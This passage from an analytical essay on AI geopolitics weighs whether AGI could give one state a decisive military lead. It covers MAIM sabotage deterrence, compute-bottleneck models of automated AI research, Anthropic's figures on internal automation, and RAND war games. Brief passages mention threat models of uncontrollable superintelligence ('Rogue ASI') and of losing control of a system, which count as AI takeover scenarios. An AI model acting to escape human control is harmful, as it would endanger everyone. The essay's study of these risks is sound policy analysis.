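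Weisiger also gives practical examples. Troops disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time, which makes breakthroughs difficult even for an attacker who knows the best route. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. For cyberattacks, the main defence he cites is the air gap, which keeps a critical computer off any outside network. Air gaps can fail, as when the Stuxnet worm reached isolated computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but he claims only that an AGI would have no reliable way across them.

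Air gaps, dispersal and concealment are stronger defenses against a sudden attack than jamming and netting, because a state can have the first three in place beforehand. Armies adopted jamming and netting after seeing the drones at work, and a cyber strike that succeeded within hours would leave no time to learn that way.

#### Willingness to use it

Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders trying to disarm a nuclear power, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one successful retaliatory attack could be intolerable. He also doubts that military victory would bring political control. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity. AI-written propaganda might harden resistance once people learned to suspect it.

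A state might gain a decisive advantage through a believable threat, without attacking or occupying its rival. But a secret cyber weapon makes a poor threat, because convincing the rival that it works may require revealing enough for the rival to fix the vulnerability it exploits.

Someone who finds each premise fairly likely should be less confident in the conclusion, because it depends on all four. If the premises were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 24 percent. They are probably not independent, because a very large lead in AI would also make fast conversion and the lack of a countermeasure more likely. The dispute about the size of the lead therefore affects those premises too.

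### An illustration: six months ahead

Suppose, as an illustration, that one state reaches AGI and its rival needs six months to catch up. If the leader can field a cyber tool in one month, it has five months to use the tool against a rival with weaker AI. If it wants a drone fleet that takes 36 months to build, the rival's AI will have caught up 30 months before the fleet is ready, so the leader will have no period in which to use the fleet against a rival with weaker AI.

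This assumes the advantage ends when the rival's AI catches up. That is reasonable for the cyber tool, because a rival with equally good AI can look for and repair the same security holes. But a rival facing drones also needs its own drones or a way to stop them. The lower half of the table therefore adds the time the rival takes to field its own version, assuming the rival works as fast as the leader.

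| | Cyber tool | Drone fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Leader fields it | Month 1 | Month 36 |
| Rival's AI catches up | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Window until the rival's AI catches up | 5 months | None |
| Rival fields its own version | Month 7 | Month 42 |
| Window until the rival has its own version | 6 months | 6 months |

If the advantage ends when the rival has its own version, and both states field weapons equally quickly, it lasts as long as the lead in AI. A difference in adoption speed can easily reverse the advantage. A rival that could build its fleet in 24 months would have it by month 30, six months before the leader. Mitre's point about adoption therefore matters much more for the drone fleet than for the cyber tool.

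The example omits a lot. The leader's research might accelerate so much that the rival never closes the gap, or the leader might use its cyber tool to damage the rival's AI project. But the rival might steal the model, or already have defences that work without AGI. The leader would receive some drones long before month 36, and it would not know the rival's schedule. The arithmetic does not show that five months of superior cyber tools would be enough to defeat a nuclear power.

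### Threatening sabotage to prevent a monopoly

"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, focuses more on what rivals would do to stop the leading state than on whether that state would win. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their strategy includes limiting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities and staying competitive, but its main safeguard is the threat of sabotage.

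Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state cannot safely ignore a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would put everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and perhaps become powerful enough to threaten everyone else. Other states therefore have reason to disable the project. They might start by covertly sabotaging a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack the data centres. A government that expected this response would not try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To reduce the risk of a wider war, they want states to make the steps of escalation clear beforehand and build large data centres away from cities.

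*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff of this kind may arise by default, because states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's AI work and was able to sabotage it, and critics doubt that either condition would be met.

Mazarr argues that no obvious threshold separates an ordinary AI project from one that justifies an attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to start a war over. In 2025, the online magazine AI Frontiers published a critique on the same theme, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Governments would watch each other's laboratories anxiously and might attack because they misread what they saw.

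Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection to MAIM is strongest against a campaign to destroy an entire AI industry. Spoiling one training run could take far less, and Hendrycks and colleagues would start there. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees a real benefit in MAIM, since mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that AI projects could become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. That would leave only the threat of ballistic attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

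Mazarr objects most deeply to the Cold War comparison. Mutual assured destruction rested on each side's ability to retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. He argues that MAIM could also reward racing, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could block their attack.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in a September 2025 article in AI Frontiers. They argued that superintelligence gives states a motive for conflict with or without MAIM, and that the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. They have a point, since rejecting the doctrine would not remove a frightened government's reasons to attack. But their argument does not solve the problem of knowing when a rival has gone too far.

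RAND researchers have proposed making such attacks less useful instead. Frelinger and Mueller's 2026 proposal, "AGI Rideout", aims to get the United States safely through the transition to AGI, however that transition unfolds. They would make the country's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", also emphasizes resilience. He would add mutual promises not to attack AI projects, better intelligence on foreign AI, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

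These proposals conflict with MAIM, because Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden AI facilities, while MAIM works only if they remain visible and vulnerable. A government's choice between them depends on how it judges the premises above. If no lead is likely to be decisive, a government that chooses resilience spends money but gives up little else. But if a rival could build, within weeks, a weapon that could not be countered, hardening data centres at home would not stop it.

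### Five scenarios in Ottawa

The Ottawa workshop took place on 26 March 2025, the day after Mitre's Senate testimony. The organisers gave about 30 participants five scenarios for 2030, based on how fast AI improves, whether people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier.

- AI Stall: AI remains near its 2025 level but becomes easier to control.
- Precarious Precipice: AI is advanced but short of AGI and mostly controllable, and society has become vulnerable to failures and misuse.
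- Hypercompetition: two or more actors have controllable superintelligence, which could lead to "hyperwar", an AI-driven conflict.
- Hyperpower: one actor has the only controllable superintelligence and could impose a global tyranny.
- Rogue ASI: nobody can control at least one superintelligence, and humanity's survival is at risk.

The Hyperpower scenario assumes a decisive lead, but the participants did not predict one. The Centre for International Governance Innovation chose the five scenarios to highlight neglected risks, and three of them involve superintelligence within five years. The report's main finding is that governments should prepare for the full range of scenarios because these developments are possible.

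For the competitive scenarios, participants suggested measures that went well beyond staying ahead, including arms control agreements among leading AI powers, limits on AI in key military decisions, and safeguards against control of AI by a single company faction, national leader or country. These suggestions imply that any unchecked leader would be a danger, whereas Washington debates usually focus on which state should lead. Participants also raised the idea of agreed "protocols" for sabotage and retaliation to prevent sudden or accidental escalation, an idea the report links to MAIM. This shows cautious interest in making sabotage predictable, but falls well short of endorsing MAIM as a strategy.

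The report also lists two opposite mistakes a country can make: adopting AI too slowly, which may lead to economic and military decline, and adopting it too widely, which may gradually remove people from important decisions.

### Would the US government control the project?

Most arguments about decisive advantage refer to "the first state with AGI", although companies were building the leading systems. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop where participants estimated how likely the US government was to lead the most important AI project.

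The organisers avoided the term AGI and defined a threshold called AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new architectures. The definition excludes work on hardware and on engineering large training runs. In principle, someone could test whether a system meets the threshold by randomly assigning teams to work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which was which. The organisers accept that nobody may ever run the test, in which case a panel of experts would have to decide whether the system qualifies.

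A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and also acquired the finished model. A law requiring a company to hand over a copy of a finished model would not be enough. Giving the White House the power to halt dangerous training would not be enough either, if the president never used it and the company deployed the model itself.

Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy made estimates, discussed them and revised them. Their central estimates averaged 34 percent, with an average 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. All these figures are conditional on AIR-10 appearing first in the United States, and by 2035, so they do not measure how likely it is to appear at all.

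| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalised company | 4% |
| Company under legal compulsion | 3% |

If the government did lead, participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 16 percent chance that such a project would reach AIR-10 first, under the same assumptions. Otherwise, a civilian department or a private company would have the system first, and an armed force would still need to obtain it and make it useful. The second premise, rapid conversion, would then depend partly on a contract, a law or an emergency order.

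The organisers also gave participants a record of 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects among them, such as the atomic bomb, but only 23 percent of past AI developments. Participants thought competition with China might push the government to act, but that AI might move too fast, and cross the AIR-10 threshold too quietly, for the government to launch a project in time.

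The sample was small, at eleven people, and discussion hardly changed their views, since their initial estimates accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones. The wide interval is therefore more informative than the 34 percent figure. It supports the organisers' advice to plan for both a public and a private project, but not a confident claim about either.

### The RAND and Perry World House papers

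Kreps and colleagues published their volume in September 2025. The editors commissioned papers from people with different views and let each use their own definition of AGI, so the volume is useful for comparing arguments but not for finding a consensus.

#### The nuclear balance

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the strongest case against a decisive advantage between nuclear powers. According to the editors' introduction, he argues that AGI would enable neither a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear state nor a perfect defence against one. An attacker would have to succeed at an extremely complex operation never tested under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move forces at random, keep systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a weapon. Even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely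 invade a nuclear peer.

This is a serious obstacle to any software-only advantage. A first cyber strike that disabled all but a few of an enemy's nuclear weapons could still end in catastrophe for the attacker. But Fearon's argument covers invasion and national survival, and great powers also compete over allies, trade and territory. Weisiger notes that most countries have no nuclear weapons, and that nuclear deterrence does not guarantee peace when lesser interests are at stake. AGI might therefore give a state a brief but valuable first-mover advantage in a regional war without making it dominant.

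Fearon worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and about mass campaigns to break down social trust. These concerns are much closer to Mitre's "malicious mentor" than to his wonder weapon.

#### Is the period before AGI the most dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that before AGI arrives, states will be unsure what their rivals can do and will tend to assume the worst. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open route to AGI would shorten this period of uncertainty. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to forecast how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a sanction, which might prevent some misunderstandings.

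Kreps assumes that governments can observe enough of each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of training. Her conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, because a fast race in secret would give each side less time to correct its mistakes. She admits that a state that is open about its progress may lose out to one that is not, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage.

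Brundage thinks speed itself creates danger. He argues that competition already leads companies to shorten safety testing, and that it will also push governments to put AI into military use. He describes a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening, and a preemptive war, in which a state attacks because it thinks a rival will soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The Cold War rivals had years to develop shared ideas about deterrence, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He proposes common safety and security standards, ways to verify them, and incentives for states and companies to take part.

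Kreps and Brundage disagree less about the period before AGI than their titles suggest, since Brundage's preemptive war would also begin before the feared capability was in use. But their timetables are very different. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, although systems with some of its properties may arrive sooner. Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A development that Kreps would call fast might therefore seem slow to Brundage, and her argument for shortening a period of decades does not necessarily apply to one of two years.

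Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control will fail because military and civilian AI are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. To reduce the uncertainty without inspecting everything, they propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to valuable markets. The idea would help a state recognise a rival's military system once it was built, but it would do less about a civilian model that could be turned to cyberattack with few outward changes.

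Karl Mueller, who later co-wrote the Rideout proposal, warns that a state might attack a rival's AGI project because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Players of Intelligence Rising had already acted out this scenario. Mueller sorts the ways to prevent such an attack into defences that make it likely to fail, threats of retaliation, and reassurance or rewards that make peace more attractive. Retaliation is the hardest to rely on, because the victim of a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination may not know whom to punish. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that players who believed there was a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

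## 2025 and 2026: can AI research speed up without more compute?

A laboratory can build a large lead from software alone only if its research speeds up on the chips it already has. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed this in their example of a tenfold speed-up. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory could run thousands of copies of them. But researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. A laboratory with a hundred times as many researchers and the same number of chips might mostly accumulate ideas it can't yet test.

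### Three different compute bottlenecks

The phrase "compute bottleneck" covers three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

- **Compute limits who can train frontier models.** This claim is about the spread of frontier capability. The Livermore panellists' forecast about who would control the most advanced models was a claim of this kind.
- **Compute limits how fast research accelerates.** This is about a laboratory that already has frontier models and wants to improve them faster.
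- **Compute limits military use.** This is about whether an armed force has enough computers, in the right places, to run a model that already exists.

Any one of these claims can be true without the others. A state with few chips may be unable to train a frontier model while laboratories with plenty of chips keep speeding up. A state that steals a model no longer needs to train one, but it still needs computers to run it. Rising training costs are good evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the second, because a laboratory may be able to test new ideas on small models.

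An armed force also needs more than compute. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a report by Andrew Lohn on AI in competition. In its summary on the *CyberAI* page, CSET warns that winning the AI race "does not guarantee any economic, social, or military benefit". The technical dispute is about the second claim, and whether a software-only advantage is possible depends on whether that claim is true.

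### The workshop on AI that builds AI

CSET held a closed workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes a day and a half of discussion among people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It gives no headcount, but it has 14 authors and names six other participants in its acknowledgements. Kathleen Fisher, a former office director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is the only author whose listed job is at a defence agency. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, both took part. Discussions there led to the Asterisk article on common ground between their two camps.

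Companies were already using their best models to help build the next ones. One machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. But Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed down some software developers.

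Participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently, so Toner and colleagues set out four versions:

- **Explosion:** AI might at first make research 20 percent more productive, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times. Faster progress helps researchers overcome each new obstacle, and people eventually have almost no part in the work.
- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but a given amount of compute and other inputs yields too little new science to keep the improvement going. Capabilities level off fairly early.
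- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks and leaves others alone, so the slow tasks set the pace. (The name comes from a rule about computer performance.) If AI made 90 percent of the work instantaneous and the other 10 percent took as long as before, research would go ten times faster and no more.
- **Expanding pie:** progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

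Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence could settle the disagreement in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. In 2025, for instance, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a quick fix. A rising share of automated tasks might also mean either that full automation is near or that companies have started with the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

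The participants still wanted better data. They suggested tracking how companies divide their spending among staff, AI agents and compute, how large the tasks they give to AI are, and how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones. Participants with government experience warned that strict disclosure laws might make companies more guarded than they are in informal conversations.

Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one now. This agreement is weak, since someone who puts the chance at 2 percent could accept it. They disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is, and also about whether AI that excels at AI research would be good at anything else. Some thought it obviously would. Others thought that each new field would need costly data collection and slow trial and error, which would give governments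 time to respond. Forethought, a research organisation, has since replied that if AI designs an algorithm that learns from few examples, the algorithm will very likely work on real-world tasks too.

Toner and colleagues list compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside data and hard-to-automate tasks, but give it only one sentence there. The workshop is therefore much better evidence of how experts think about automation than of whether compute would limit it.

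### A model with two inputs

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research. If K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of research labour (human or AI) and Y is research output, then

Y = [0.5K^r + 0.5L^r]^(1/r)

The number r determines the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If s is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute. If s is below 1, research needs both inputs, so adding labour without more compute eventually stops helping.

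Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that Y = 1 is today's pace of research. A laboratory then uses AI to raise L, its research labour, to 100 while K, its compute, stays at 1.

- If s = 0.5, then r = −1 and Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2.
- If s = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so Y = 10.
- If s = 2, then r = 0.5 and Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

The same hundredfold increase in labour therefore makes research 2, 10 or 30 times faster, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. The differences grow as the laboratory adds more labour.

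| s | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 10,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace | Labour needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Impossible |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 | Impossible |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 | About 810 times |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit | About 28 times |

The tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind is impossible in the first two rows, however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. It is possible in the third row, although compute still imposes a ceiling. Anyone arguing that compute is a bottleneck therefore has to show more than that s is below 1, because a ceiling of 32 times today's pace could still allow a very large lead. Six months of research at that pace would equal 16 years at the current rate, compared with one year if the pace only doubled.

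Giving compute and labour equal weights is a simplification. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if a company spends efficiently, the weight on each input should match its share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With weights of one-third for labour and two-thirds for compute, the three results in the worked example fall from 2, 10 and 30 to about 1.5, 4.6 and 16.

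The example also assumes that a laboratory can find the chips to run its AI researchers without taking any from its experiments. In practice, both need the same chips. Better algorithms ease this constraint because they let a laboratory run more AI researchers on each chip.

Finally, a burst of research does not guarantee lasting acceleration, because good ideas may get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025) include this effect in their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* When s is above 1, they find that progress explodes only if AI labour grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. When s is below 1, it explodes only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed human staff could have set off the explosion without AI. They consider this condition fairly implausible.

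### Why s is hard to estimate

#### Borrowing a figure from factories

The research organisation Epoch AI used an example from American manufacturing, where one study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. With equal weights on labour and capital, that figure would limit AI research to about six times today's pace. Forethought accepts the arithmetic but gives several reasons why AI research might be less constrained than manufacturing.

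Economists usually estimate s from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two. Automated research could change the ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. Factory data also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making all the workers smarter or faster thinkers. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that research would go six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one. The sample is tiny and the speedup is hard to guess, but the factory data do leave out a real effect.

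Forethought also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips as its algorithms become more efficient. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Forethought points out that the world has been able to run fewer near-frontier experiments over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought says it did not. This is good evidence against a very tight bottleneck, but weaker evidence about research a hundred times larger, since laboratories might have coped with the shortage by using up the easiest efficiency gains.

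Forethought's own estimate is that r is between −0.2 and 0, which means that s is between 0.83 and 1. It chose this range mainly because it finds the lower ceilings implausible. A limit of ten times today's pace seems too low to Forethought, given everything that unlimited AI researchers could optimise, but it admits that a sceptic could reject this judgement and accept a low ceiling. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better algorithms alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, and calls the analysis a rough research note.

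#### Measuring it in AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate s from AI companies' behaviour. They reasoned that when wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company will use more compute per employee, and that the increase will be larger if compute is a good substitute for people. If s is 2, for example, a 10 percent rise in relative wages should lead to about 20 percent more compute per employee.

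They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25 years. In their basic model s was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, s was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

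The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and both depend on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report that gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that is almost the reverse, with 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year going to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

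A constant ratio is especially damaging to the second model, which is supposed to show how companies trade near-frontier experiments against labour. Whitfill and Wu calculate research compute from training compute and then control for training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Only the number of employees can change the compute-to-labour ratio. They admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

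The basic model's result is also less certain than its headline figure suggests. Whitfill and Wu report that the model still showed substitution in every alternative calculation they tried. But when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, s fell to 0.89, just below the line between the two theories. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which calls these findings "inconclusive" in its paper.

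Cunningham and colleagues suggest better ways to find out. A laboratory could randomly give its teams different amounts of staff and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The randomised experiment would be the most useful, because it would directly measure the number missing from the table above. But it would cover only modest changes, so someone who expects AI labour to grow ten-thousandfold could reasonably say the result did not apply.

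### What AI is doing inside the laboratories

By 2026 there was much more evidence about how AI companies use AI in their own research, most of it from the companies themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports on an index that Anthropic published in September. According to Anthropic, its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" refers to AL4 on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large portions of tasks under close direction. None was at AL5, where AI would work without people.

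Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of employees. That could eventually allow an independent check of the 26 percent figure, which for now is the company's own measurement.

The figure also measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and Claude cut that time to zero while the rest of the work took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since supervising it takes time. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and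 engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Counting them as 30,000 extra researchers in the model would be a mistake, because one agent may do much less than one person.

Amdahl's law already seems to apply at Anthropic. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the company's new bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code. Anthropic says energy and chip shortages could stall progress, but considers this unlikely because the trends have not flattened so far. That argument is weak, since a compute limit might barely show until AI labour was much more plentiful. With s at 0.83, for example, doubling research labour speeds up research by about 40 percent, almost the same as with s at 1.

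Tests of research skill show fast but uneven progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a paper is much easier than deciding what to study. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. They also report that in companies' tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but still do badly on complex debugging.

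In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour valuable enough to give it chips that could have run experiments. This is not enough to determine s, because a company might make the same choice simply because its AI had become more capable.

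### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Nine economists and AI researchers, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, take a different approach in a September 2026 paper. Their approach does not require knowing s. They ask whether each improvement in AI speeds up AI research enough to make the next improvement come faster, even if human staff and compute do not grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

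Their test multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

- **The return to research** is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
- **The response of research to AI** is how much research effort rises when AI becomes one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. This is the number they know least about.
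- **The response of AI to better algorithms** is how much the index rises as algorithms become more efficient. They put this at about 6.5.

The product exceeds 1 only if the middle number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per index point. They assume that AI gave little or no help in February 2025. By 2026, the index had risen 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A 9 percent gain compounded 16 times gives about that fourfold increase. To reach the threshold over the same period, AI would have had to make researchers roughly nine times as productive.

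The 9 percent figure is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineering raises total research output by less, because research also needs experiments. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so the recent gain per point may be above the average. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

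The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 figure of threefold improvement in algorithms per year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If algorithms improved tenfold while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. The finding that acceleration is not yet sustaining itself is therefore reasonable, but different growth figures could reverse it.

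Scarce compute can still weaken this loop. If experiments become scarce, each improvement in AI will add less to research, and the middle number will fall. A shortage of training compute could also matter, because some new algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little training compute to use them. They add that developers may have found such algorithms because their compute was growing, and might find different ones if it stopped growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the same feedback loop in more detail, but explicitly leaves out the conditions under which scarce training or experimental compute would prevent an explosion, so an explosion in that model is not evidence that one would occur despite scarce compute.

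### What more chips would be worth

The strict case, with no new chips, isolates the effect of software, but companies are buying hardware quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be slower than the one through better algorithms. Politics could also limit it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

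Compute would matter in a contest between states even if s were high. Suppose two rivals have the same AI model, and AI does nearly all the research, but one has a tenth of the other's chips. The rival with fewer chips can run a tenth as many experiments and AI researchers. In the two-input formula, its research output is a tenth of the other's, whatever the value of s. The gap in progress would be narrower if large numbers of researchers duplicated each other's work, which Whitfill and Wu allow for, but the state with more chips would still be faster.

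Toner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the formula. They expect highly automated research to make a compute advantage more valuable, because a company with more chips could run more copies of its AI researchers or run them faster. This would still be true if models became more efficient, since the company could run more copies of those too. They suggest that controls on compute could help the United States and its allies slow down competitors. Stealing a model would help a rival less than it does today, because the thief would also need enough chips to keep improving it. A military advantage that seemed to come only from better software could therefore depend on having had more chips for research.

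## October 2025 to July 2026: officials face simulated AGI crises

By 2026 specialists still disagreed about decisive leads and compute bottlenecks, and a government in an AGI crisis would probably have to act before they agreed. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players face such a crisis as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND's researchers expect AGI policy to develop more through crises than through policies made in advance, so they want to know what officials would wish they had prepared.

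According to Girven, RAND ran 52 sessions using nine scenarios in the year to October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours in total. At two hours each, the sessions averaged 13 to 14 players, for a total of about 700, though some people may have played more than once. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says on its web page that it has run "hundreds" of simulations.

Players need no preparation, so RAND can easily repeat a scenario with different groups and collect many people's concerns. But when fourteen people share two hours, each has less than nine minutes, even before subtracting time for the briefings. That makes the format a poor way to check whether a plan would work.

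### Two Moonshots: a Chinese programme and an American claim

Two Moonshots opens with the report of China's US$200 billion, 12-month AGI programme. Players question the expert who briefs them, discuss what the United States should try to achieve, and go through courses of action from their staffs before making a recommendation. They represent the interests of their office in the game but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

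In the second turn, a leading American AI company that has crossed a performance threshold it claims represents AGI asks for direct government support. The players discuss this in the same way, and at the end the facilitator asks whether their earlier advice still looks right. Some groups in the series also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to find steps that might have prevented it or limited the damage.

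The first turn suggests that the United States may fall behind, and the second that it may already be ahead. Neither briefing establishes how close anyone is to AGI. A programme with a 12-month target might take five years or fail, and a company that wants public money gains if officials believe its claim. Predd and colleagues report that players saw the need to judge both claims and wanted the government to improve its own understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad.

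Players planned for AGI within a year because that was part of the scenario, so their advice is not evidence of when they expected AGI to arrive.

#### How beliefs went with advice

The players had the same intelligence but gave different advice. Predd and colleagues link the differences to a few judgements.

| What a player thought | Advice that went with it |
|---|---|
| The first country with AGI gains an advantage from being first | Respond more aggressively, and cut short the government's usual procedures to do it in time |
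| Falling behind China is a bigger danger than AI's threat to humanity | Hold back China's AI progress or speed up America's |
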